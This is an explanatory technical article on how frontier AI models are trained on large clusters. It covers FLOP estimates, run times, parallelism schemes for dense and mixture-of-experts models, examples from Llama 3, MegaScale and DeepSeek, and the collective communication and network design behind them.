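# Large AI training clusters and the pace at which frontier models are replaced and deployed

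## What a training run needs and how its size is measured

A training cluster is a large group of processors, joined by a fast network, on which a developer trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train their most capable models, known as frontier models, on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. They now replace those models every few weeks or months. How long it takes to train a new model depends on how much computation the model requires and how much the cluster can do in a day.

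Most frontier models are large language models. Such a model takes in text and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The numbers by which the model multiplies are its parameters. A new model's parameters are more or less random, so its predictions are useless. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the predictions become good.

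### One training step

In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model layer by layer. This forward pass predicts the next token at every position in the text. The cluster then compares the predictions with the actual next tokens to calculate an error. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and calculates how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would change the error. These values make up the gradient. The cluster then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error before starting the next batch.

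Meta has documented one large training run in unusual detail, that of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, with about 16 million tokens per batch at full scale. That comes to nearly a million steps. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. To finish sooner, a developer therefore has to split the work within each step among more processors.

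The work splits well because most of the multiplications in a step do not depend on each other. An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Common ones include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, describes them as far more effective for AI work than ordinary central processors because they are efficient at parallel computation.

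The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. A training run's size is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which Meta used to train Llama 3, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training.

Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each of Meta's H100 chips achieved 400 trillion FLOP per second in practice, and at that rate a single chip would need about 3,000 years. The model also would not fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, because its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

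### Counting the operations

A simple formula gives the size of a run:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The factor of 6 comes from three calculations that each take 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. The first is the forward pass, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The other two are in the backward pass. One finds the gradient for a layer's parameters, which is needed to update them, and the other finds the gradient for the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation into the previous layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, gives the derivation for a layer with *n* parameters: three matrix products at 2*n* FLOP each, or 6*n* per token. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the same count.

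For Llama 3 405B the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches Meta's own figure.

The formula omits the computation for the update itself. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats this as negligible because one update serves a whole batch. The formula also omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the text. This part grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the formula with a fuller count, which came out 12% higher for the small model Llama 2 7B. An error of that size matters little for frontier models, because their developers often publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens.

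The word "active" matters much more, because a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to the size of its training run. Many models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers are made up of alternative blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. Only the parameters used for a given token count in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total but uses 13 billion for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 405B took about 29 times as much, with nearly the same total number of parameters and somewhat fewer tokens.

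### From operations to days

A second formula turns FLOP into time:

**run time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database of models, puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%. Smaller runs can do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion FLOP per second per chip when training its models on 128 H100s, a utilisation of 56%. The Llama Team reached 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384.

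Some of the arithmetic that a chip does perform does not count either. To save memory, developers may discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. This adds a second forward pass to every step, as the operation count in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) shows, and so raises the work from about 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter and token without training the model any further.

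For Llama 3 405B, the measured speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip already includes utilisation, so the calculation is short:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

Each step takes about six seconds at this rate. The real run must have lasted longer than 67 days, since hardware failures interrupted it and Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it. With 8,192 chips throughout, the run would have taken about 125 days.

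One can also use the formula to find the number of chips. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on H100s at 40% utilisation:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 160,000 chips

That is ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who could train entirely in 8 bits at the same utilisation would need only about 80,000.

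Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data by the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and, by the estimate of Epoch AI's Josh You in the same article, about a third as good. Epoch AI puts the run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by the number of chips and the duration gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, or some 30% of peak. That rate is plausible, but it doesn't confirm the leak, because Epoch AI calculated its total from the hardware and the duration. A run of this size would take about 37 days on Meta's 16,384 H100s at the speed they reached for Llama 3.

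Many other closed models don't have even a leaked figure. Epoch AI infers their training FLOP by comparing their scores on standard tests with those of models whose training FLOP it knows. When it tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a difference of 20% or 50% between two such estimates is not meaningful.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

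The runs above are pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which the Llama Team defines as any training outside pretraining, turns the base model into a usable assistant and improves particular skills such as coding and reasoning. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It needs no backward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6, but a popular product keeps producing tokens for as long as it is offered. Pretraining, post-training and inference all draw on the same supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 roughly evenly between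 research and training on one side and inference on the other.

### What a number of chips refers to

News about AI hardware is full of chip counts, and they often refer to different things.

The number of chips a company owns can be very different from the number its AI lab uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Yet Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic the equivalent of 1.19 million. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their frontier labs get only a share because both companies also use the chips for other products and Google rents some of its own out.

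A company's chips are also spread over many places. One of the larger sites at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves mainly or only Anthropic. It held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (The largest AI data center in the world is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.)

Even chips at the same site may not all work on the same job. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s out of a cluster of about 24,000 in a single building. The run-time formula should count only the chips used in the job. Counting a company's whole fleet, or a whole campus, can make a run look many times faster than it could be.

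The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up the capacity of different chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. The 700,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana therefore count as 470,000 H100-equivalents. In an example from Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a million of Google's newer TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million.

The unit measures peak arithmetic but does not measure memory or the links between chips, which matter a good deal, especially for inference. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026. By its count, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

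### Why cluster size and the pace of new models belong together

A new base model cannot exist until its pretraining run ends, and the run-time formula can be used to estimate how long that takes. At 40% utilisation, the 160,000 H100s of the second example would complete a run the size of Llama 3 405B's in a week and one the size of GPT-4's in four days. Utilisation would probably be lower with so many chips on a comparatively small job, but larger clusters clearly allow shorter runs.

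Developers have used most of this speed to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs. Developers who do not want to lengthen their runs further have to train on more chips instead.

A long run also keeps its chips from other work. Speaking to Transformer, You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, by his estimate, and would have had to commit about half of them for three months while it also needed chips for experiments and for its users. He called that "pretty irresponsible". A developer with a larger fleet can start such a run earlier and finish it sooner, but others can still release new models in the meantime by giving an existing base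 model more post-training.

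## Dividing one model among thousands of processors

A chip can only calculate with numbers that are in its memory, and the parameters are a small part of what training has to keep there. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's engineers add up the memory needed to train a model the size of Llama 3 405B:

| What the chips must hold | Bytes per parameter | Total |
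|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 810 GB |
| Gradients | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Optimizer state | 12 | 4,860 GB |
| Activations, for inputs of about 8,000 tokens | – | 5,575 GB |

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. The other 4 bytes hold a more precise copy of the parameter, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs.

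Parameters, gradients and optimizer state take up 18 bytes per parameter, or 7,290 GB in total. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs more than 90 of them before it processes any text. Storing the activations as well brings the number to more than 160.

### Data parallelism and sharding

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. The developer makes many copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one a different share of the batch. At the end of the step, the replicas add up their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange in which every participant contributes numbers and receives the sum. All replicas then make the same update, so they stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one replica had processed the whole batch.

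This exchange happens once per step, and much of it can overlap with the backward pass because the gradients of the last layers are ready first. But plain data parallelism doesn't save memory. Every replica must hold the whole model, and 128 replicas store the same optimizer state 128 times.

The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) removes the duplicates. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it replaces the all-reduce with two other exchanges. The first is a reduce-scatter, in which each chip receives the summed gradients for only one slice of the parameters. The chip keeps the optimizer state for that slice and updates the parameters in it. The chips then send each other their updated slices in an all-gather. Together, the two exchanges move no more data than the all-reduce.

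Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits the parameters as well. Each chip collects a layer's parameters just before using them and discards them afterwards, so it has to collect them again for the backward pass. Meta used FSDP for Llama 3 but kept the parameters in memory between the forward and backward passes, which took more memory but avoided collecting them a second time.

Even with sharding, the batch size limits how many replicas can work at once. Llama 3's batches of 16 million tokens contained about 2,000 sequences, or stretches of text that the model processes as one input, of 8,192 tokens each. Each replica needs at least one sequence, so if every GPU had been its own replica, Meta could have kept only about 2,000 of its 16,384 GPUs busy. Larger batches would occupy more GPUs, but beyond some size they add little to what the model learns per step. Several GPUs therefore have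 to work on the same sequence.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications among GPUs. Each layer of Llama 3 405B has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, multiplying the 16,384 numbers that represent it by a matrix with 53,248 columns. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each GPU holds 6,656 of those columns, computes the corresponding part of the result, and multiplies that part by its share of the next matrix. The GPUs then have to add up their eight partial results before the next layer can start. Attention divides in a similar way because it consists of 128 parallel calculations, called heads, and each GPU can take 16 of them.

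In the usual design, the GPUs exchange and sum their results after each attention block and each feed-forward block, in both the forward and the backward pass, which makes four exchanges per layer. These exchanges are hard to overlap with other work because the next calculation needs the sum. Developers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism within one server, where eight GPUs have much faster links to each other than to the rest of the cluster. Splitting a matrix further also leaves each GPU with smaller multiplications, which it performs less efficiently.

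A companion technique, sequence parallelism, takes the lighter operations that run between the large multiplications and splits them across processors by token position. These operations involve little arithmetic but produce a lot of activations.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into stages and assigns each stage to a different group of chips. Each stage sends activations to the next stage in the forward pass and gradients to the previous one in the backward pass. Only this data has to pass between stages, so they can sit in different servers. For one 8,192-token sequence in Llama 3 405B, about 270 MB passes between adjacent stages in each direction (8,192 × 16,384 numbers at two bytes each).

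The weakness of a pipeline is that its stages sit idle for part of each step. At the start, the later stages wait for the first results to reach them, and at the end the stages run out of work one after another. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into microbatches, so that a stage can start on the next microbatch as soon as it has passed on the previous one.

Suppose there are *p* stages and *m* microbatches, and each stage takes one unit of time per microbatch. The last stage starts after *p* − 1 units and then works for *m* units. The whole pass takes *m* + *p* − 1 units, of which each stage works *m*. The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, so the idle share is the same for the whole step:

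**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)**

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, this gives 15 ÷ 79, or 19%. With only 16 microbatches it gives 48%.

Interleaving reduces idle time by giving each GPU several short groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long group. In a pipeline of four GPUs and eight groups, for example, the first GPU takes groups 1 and 5 and the second takes groups 2 and 6. With *v* groups per GPU, a microbatch gets through each group in 1/*v* of the time, so the pipeline fills and empties *v* times as fast. Idle time falls from (*p* − 1)/*m* to (*p* − 1)/(*v* × *m*) of the working time. In the example with 16 stages and 64 microbatches, four groups per GPU would reduce the idle share of total time from 19% to 5.5%, but data would have to move between GPUs about four times as often.

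Stages also need equal amounts of work, because the slowest one limits the speed of the whole pipeline. In addition to running their layers, the first stage turns tokens into vectors, and the last calculates the output probabilities and the error. Meta therefore gave the first and last stages of Llama 3 405B seven layers each and the other 14 stages eight each.

### Context parallelism

Longer inputs produce more activations. Context parallelism divides a sequence among chips by position, so each chip holds the activations for only part of the text. Most of the model processes each token separately, so the chips don't need to exchange data for those steps. They do need to exchange data for attention, because every token draws on the tokens before it. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and the match between its query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's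 value it takes in. A chip doesn't have to send its queries to the other chips, but it needs keys and values from them.

In many systems the chips pass keys and values around in blocks. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the two usual patterns. In the other, every chip sends different data to every other chip. Meta chose to collect all keys and values before attention starts, although the GPUs have to wait for them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the wait is short because the model has 128 query heads but only 8 key and 8 value heads, so there is little to send. The arithmetic in attention also grows with the square of the input's length, while the data to exchange grows only in proportion to the length.

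Giving each chip one consecutive piece of a sequence would divide the work unequally, because later tokens have more predecessors. Meta cut each sequence into twice as many pieces as there were chips sharing it and gave each chip one early and one late piece.

Short inputs do not justify the exchange. Nvidia's engineers recommend context parallelism from about 8,000 tokens and advise against it below 4,000.

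### Llama 3's layout

Meta combined these methods in three layouts as the training of Llama 3 405B progressed:

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Tokens per sequence | Sequences per replica | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 16 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 16 | 38% |

In the second layout, the eight GPUs of a server shared the matrices of each layer, and 16 servers formed a pipeline. One replica therefore took 128 GPUs, and the 16,384 GPUs held 128 replicas. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters, which take 6.3 GB. Their optimizer state would have taken another 38 GB, but sharding it across the 128 replicas left 0.3 GB on each GPU.

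GPUs communicated much more often at some levels than at others. Each GPU handled eight layers and 16 sequences per step. If it processed the sequences one at a time, it exchanged partial results within its server about 500 times in a six-second step. It combined its gradients with those of other replicas only once per step. Meta therefore used the fastest links for tensor parallelism and the slowest for data parallelism.

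Meta attributes the drop in utilisation between the first two layouts to each replica receiving a smaller share of the batch, and the pipeline formula gives a similar result. If each microbatch holds one sequence and each interleaved group holds one layer, which fits Meta's description of the first and last groups, the idle share would be 5.5% with 32 microbatches and 10.5% with 16. That alone would reduce utilisation from 43% to about 41%.

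Near the end of pretraining, Meta lengthened the input sequences to 131,072 tokens. It used context parallelism to split each sequence 16 ways, so each GPU still handled 8,192 tokens of a sequence at a time. Without this split, each GPU would have had to store activations for 16 times as many tokens. Meta also reduced the number of model replicas from 128 to 8, so each replica used 2,048 GPUs, and kept the batch at 16 million tokens.

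### How MegaScale raised utilisation

ByteDance achieved higher utilisation on older chips. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, its MegaScale system reached 55.2% while training a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Megatron-LM, the open-source Nvidia training software on which ByteDance built MegaScale, reached 41.2% with the same model size and batch, so MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast. Training on 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days with MegaScale, compared with 2.37 days with Megatron-LM.

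To find out where the gain came from, Jiang and colleagues added their changes one after another on 256 GPUs. Utilisation there rose from 47.7% to 65.3%:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Calculating attention and feed-forward blocks side by side instead of in sequence | 4.6 |
| Limiting attention to a window of nearby tokens | 1.0 |
| Running exchanges during computation | 6.2 |
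| Faster code for individual operations | 1.7 |
| Better data loading and other improvements | 1.1 |
| A different optimizer, LAMB, with a batch three times as large | 3.0 |

The largest gain came from overlapping communication with computation. For tensor parallelism, MegaScale cuts a large matrix multiplication into chunks and transfers the data for one chunk while the GPU computes another. For data parallelism, it starts collecting the first parameters while the GPUs are still loading the training text. For pipeline parallelism, it separates a GPU's sending from its receiving, so a slow transfer in one direction does not block the other.

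But 8.6 of the 17.6 points came from changes to the model or to the way it learns, so a developer who keeps the standard design would gain less. Jiang and colleagues checked that these changes do no harm, but only on a model with 13 billion parameters. The contributions may also differ on 12,288 GPUs, where communication takes up more of each step. With the batch size held constant, MegaScale's utilisation fell from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288.

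Training speed depends on the chip as well as on utilisation. MegaScale's 55.2% utilisation was equivalent to 176 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, less than half of what Meta got from each H100 at 41%. A faster chip is harder to keep supplied with data because it finishes its arithmetic sooner.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3 405B and ByteDance's test model are dense, meaning every token uses all the parameters. Since then, many developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain alternative blocks, called experts, and each token uses only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. The chips have to store all 685 billion, along with their gradients and optimizer state, but do only about an eighteenth as much arithmetic as for a dense model of that size. This leaves much less computation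 to overlap with communication.

Tensor parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models poorly, because the experts are small and splitting them makes the multiplications smaller still. Expert parallelism instead places whole experts on different chips. In each layer that has experts, a router selects some of them for each token. The token's data is sent to the chips holding those experts, and the results are sent back after the calculation. Both transfers are all-to-all exchanges, in which any chip may have data for any other. The backward pass also requires these exchanges.

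This works badly when the router sends many tokens to the same experts, because the other chips must wait for the ones that hold those experts. The exchanges are also slow. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that unoptimised exchanges across several servers can take up to 60% of training time.

Activations are another difficulty because neither expert nor pipeline parallelism reduces the memory they take up. Nvidia's engineers calculate that DeepSeek-V3, in one layout on 256 GPUs, would need 199.5 GB per GPU, including 131 GB for activations. To save memory, Nvidia recalculates only the activations that are large and need little computation to reproduce, rather than repeating the whole forward pass. This saves 42 GB and adds less than 5% to the computation.

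Attention and experts also need different layouts, because attention's large matrices divide well while experts are better left whole. Nvidia's software now groups the same GPUs in two ways, a technique called Parallel Folding. Nvidia's layout for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s has eight pipeline stages of 128 GPUs. For attention, each stage's 128 GPUs form 64 pairs, and each pair splits the matrices between its two GPUs and processes its own part of the batch. For the experts, the same 128 GPUs form two groups of 64, and each GPU in a group holds four of a layer's 256 experts.

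Nvidia's engineers measured 368 trillion FLOP per second per GPU with this layout. That is 37% of the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, but only 19% of its peak for 8-bit numbers, which the run used for much of its arithmetic. Utilisation figures for 8-bit training are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak they refer to. Nvidia's test of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, is easier to compare with Llama 3 because it used 16-bit numbers. It reached 320 trillion FLOP per second per GPU on 256 H100s, or 32% of peak, while Meta reached 41% with Llama 3 on 64 times as many GPUs. Nvidia also forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, so an actual training run might do worse.

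The lower utilisation is usually worth accepting. According to Nvidia's engineers, recent mixture-of-experts models have cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality. A drop of ten percentage points in utilisation is small by comparison.

Newer hardware recovers some of the loss and changes the best layout. Nvidia's GB200 has 192 GB of memory per GPU, and its fast links connect 72 GPUs instead of eight, so a group of 64 GPUs that shares the experts no longer has to use the slower network. On these chips, Nvidia's engineers needed no tensor parallelism for DeepSeek-V3 and only four pipeline stages, and they measured 1,048 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. The main bottleneck had then shifted from communication to the servers' CPUs, which could not issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough.

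ByteDance has also adapted its system for mixture-of-experts models. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports up to 1.88 times the utilisation of Megatron-LM for a model with 352 billion parameters on 1,440 GPUs of the H100's generation. The gain is larger than the 1.34 times for the dense model, as one would expect if communication takes more time in mixture-of-experts training. But Megatron-LM changed between the two comparisons, so the ratios have different baselines.

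### DeepSeek-V4

The largest model in DeepSeek's 2026 series has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Llama 3 405B. It uses 49 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula for training FLOP gives 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of Llama 3 405B's total.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek overlaps the exchange of tokens with computation. It divides the experts on each chip into small groups called waves. The chip starts processing a wave as soon as its tokens have arrived, while the tokens for the next wave are on their way and the results of the previous one are going back. DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times over software that does not combine the steps in this way, but for ordinary inference, not training.

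The exchange disappears completely behind the computation if the links are fast enough for the chip:

**chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ FLOP per token ÷ bytes sent per token**

Let *h* be the length of the vector that represents a token and *d* the width of an expert's inner layer. An expert has three matrices of *h* × *d* parameters each, and each parameter takes 2 FLOP per token, for a total of 6*hd* FLOP. Sending the vector to the expert takes one byte per number and returning the result takes two, for a total of 3*h* bytes. The ratio of computation to data transferred is therefore 2*d*, or 6,144 FLOP per byte for DeepSeek-V4's largest model. At that ratio, a link speed of 1 GB per second is enough for 6.1 trillion FLOP per second, and an H100 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 320 GB per second.

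Since *h* cancels out, the requirement depends only on the width of the experts. A model with narrower experts needs faster links to keep its chips busy.

DeepSeek's choice of optimizer also affected how it could divide the model. Adam updates each parameter separately, so ZeRO can split a matrix anywhere. For most of DeepSeek-V4, the company instead used an optimizer called Muon, which needs the gradients of a whole matrix to calculate an update. DeepSeek therefore assigned complete matrices to chips. Outside the experts, no chip managed more than five matrices, and evening out the sizes usually took less than 10% extra memory. For the experts, DeepSeek also rounded the gradients to 16 bits before sending them, which halved the traffic. The chips then added them in 32 bits so that rounding errors would not accumulate.

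## Exchanging results over the network

However a developer divides a model, the chips have to exchange results throughout every training step. Most of these exchanges are collective operations, in which every processor in a group has to call the same operation. *Monitoring Collective Communication Among GPUs* (2021) lists five of them in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. Replicas use three of these, all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather, to combine gradients and share updated parameters. The other two are broadcast, in which one GPU sends its data to all the others, and reduce, in which only one GPU receives the sum.

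### An all-reduce with four GPUs

Suppose four GPUs have each calculated gradients for the same parameters and now need the sum. Three of them could send their gradients to the fourth, which would add up all four sets and send the result back. But the fourth GPU's link would then carry three full sets of data in each direction, and with 1,000 GPUs it would carry 999.

A ring spreads the traffic evenly. Each GPU sends only to its right-hand neighbour and receives only from its left-hand one, and GPU 4 sends to GPU 1. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe the version that Meta uses, which starts with a reduce-scatter. Each GPU cuts its data into four portions. GPU 1 sends portion 1, GPU 2 sends portion 2, and so on. The receiver adds its own values to the portion and passes the result on in the next step. In this example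 each portion is a single number, and bold type marks the numbers that have just changed:

| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| Step 1 | 1, 2, 3, **4004** | **11**, 20, 30, 40 | 100, **220**, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, **3300**, 4000 |
| Step 2 | 1, 2, **3303**, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, **4044** | **111**, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, **2220**, 3300, 4000 |
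| Step 3 | 1, **2222**, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, **3333**, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, **4444** | **1111**, 2220, 3300, 4000 |

Each GPU now has the complete sum for one portion. In the all-gather that follows, the GPUs pass these complete portions around the ring and overwrite their partial ones. After three more steps, all four GPUs hold 1111, 2222, 3333 and 4444.

With *n* GPUs, the ring takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and each step moves 1/*n* of the data over every link. A step also has a fixed delay, the latency, which passes before anything arrives at all. This gives the cost:

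**time ≈ 2(n − 1)/n × data ÷ bandwidth + 2(n − 1) × latency**

Take 400 MB of gradients, links of 100 GB per second and a latency of 20 microseconds:

| GPUs in the ring | Transfer time | Latency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 ms | 0.1 ms | 6.1 ms |
| 16 | 7.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 8.1 ms |
| 200 | 8.0 ms | 8.0 ms | 16 ms |
| 1,024 | 8.0 ms | 41 ms | 49 ms |
| 16,384 | 8.0 ms | 655 ms | 663 ms |

The transfer time never exceeds 8 ms, twice the time it takes to send the data once. In small groups of GPUs, it makes up nearly all of the total time, so only faster links would help. Latency grows with each added GPU. With 16,384 GPUs, a portion is only 24 KB and takes a quarter of a microsecond to send, but the next GPU has to wait 20 microseconds for it.

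### Trees and hierarchies

With 1,024 GPUs, a tree needs only 20 steps, while a ring needs 2,046. The GPUs combine their data in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until one has the total, which goes back down the same way. But a simple tree sends the full data in every step, so the 400 MB would take about 80 ms, longer than with the ring. With only 4 MB, the tree would take 1.2 ms and the ring 41 ms.

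Recursive halving keeps the number of rounds low without sending more data. Each GPU first swaps half its data with a neighbour, then a quarter with a GPU two places away, then an eighth with one four places away. After ten rounds, each of 1,024 GPUs has the sum for its own slice. Recursive doubling then gathers the slices in another ten rounds. Both stages together would take 8.4 ms for the 400 MB if the network could carry all the traffic at full speed.

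Meta needed such methods for Llama 4, the successor to Llama 3. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that NCCL offered only a ring for all-gather and reduce-scatter at the time, and that latency between distant racks slowed the ring badly. Meta's engineers therefore adopted methods long used on CPU-based supercomputers.

A hierarchy also shortens the exchange. Suppose the 16,384 GPUs sit in 256 racks of 64. The GPUs in each rack first perform a reduce-scatter, so each holds the rack's sum for one sixty-fourth of the data. Each GPU then performs an all-reduce with the 255 GPUs that hold the same slice in other racks, and an all-gather within each rack gives every GPU the full result. This takes 636 steps instead of 32,766, and the GPUs sum only 6.25 MB slices over the slower network between racks. With links of 900 GB per second inside the racks,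 the time would fall from 663 ms to about 14 ms.

### Links within a rack, a building and a region

Network engineers call links within a rack scale-up, links between racks scale-out, and links between distant buildings scale-across. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) uses all three terms in its title. This Meta post introduces the company's first liquid-cooled rack of network equipment.

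Inside a rack, Nvidia's NVLink joins up to 72 GPUs into one domain. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* gives its speed on the GB300 generation as 1.8 TB per second per GPU, or 900 GB per second in each direction. Each GPU connects to the rest of the cluster at 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. A GPU can therefore exchange data about nine times as fast with GPUs in its own rack as with those outside it.

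Most GPU clusters connect their racks through layers of switches. Data travels up through as many layers as necessary and then down to its destination, usually with several possible paths. Karfakis and colleagues contrast this with direct-connect designs such as the torus.

Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus. Each chip has direct links to six neighbours, and the links at each edge of the grid wrap around to the opposite edge. Every row of chips therefore forms a ring that can be used for an all-reduce. However, data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between, crossing up to 24 links in a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips.

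Google combines the torus with optical circuit switches, which use small mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. Each connection stays in place until the mirrors move, and unlike the switches in a GPU cluster, these don't read the address on each packet of data. Google can use them to join blocks of TPUs into a torus of the shape a job needs and to leave out a broken block.

### Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs

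Meta's clusters grew from 4,000 to 24,000 and then 129,000 GPUs in less than two years, according to Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025). The largest was too big for one building. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Meta emptied five working data centers to make room for its 129,000 H100s.

Each building in Meta's design has three layers of switches. Rack switches connect the GPUs within a rack, cluster switches connect the racks of an "AI zone", and aggregator switches connect the zones. Direct links between the aggregator switches of different buildings join the buildings into a single network. According to the summary in ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, a zone holds 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs and a building holds up to eight zones. At those sizes, 100,000 GPUs need at least four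 buildings.

Latency rises with each layer because the data passes through more switches and longer cables. Si and colleagues compare it with the latency inside a rack:

| Location of the two GPUs | Latency relative to the same rack |
|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 |
| Different racks in the same zone | 7 |
| Different zones in the same building | 15 |
| Different buildings | 30 |

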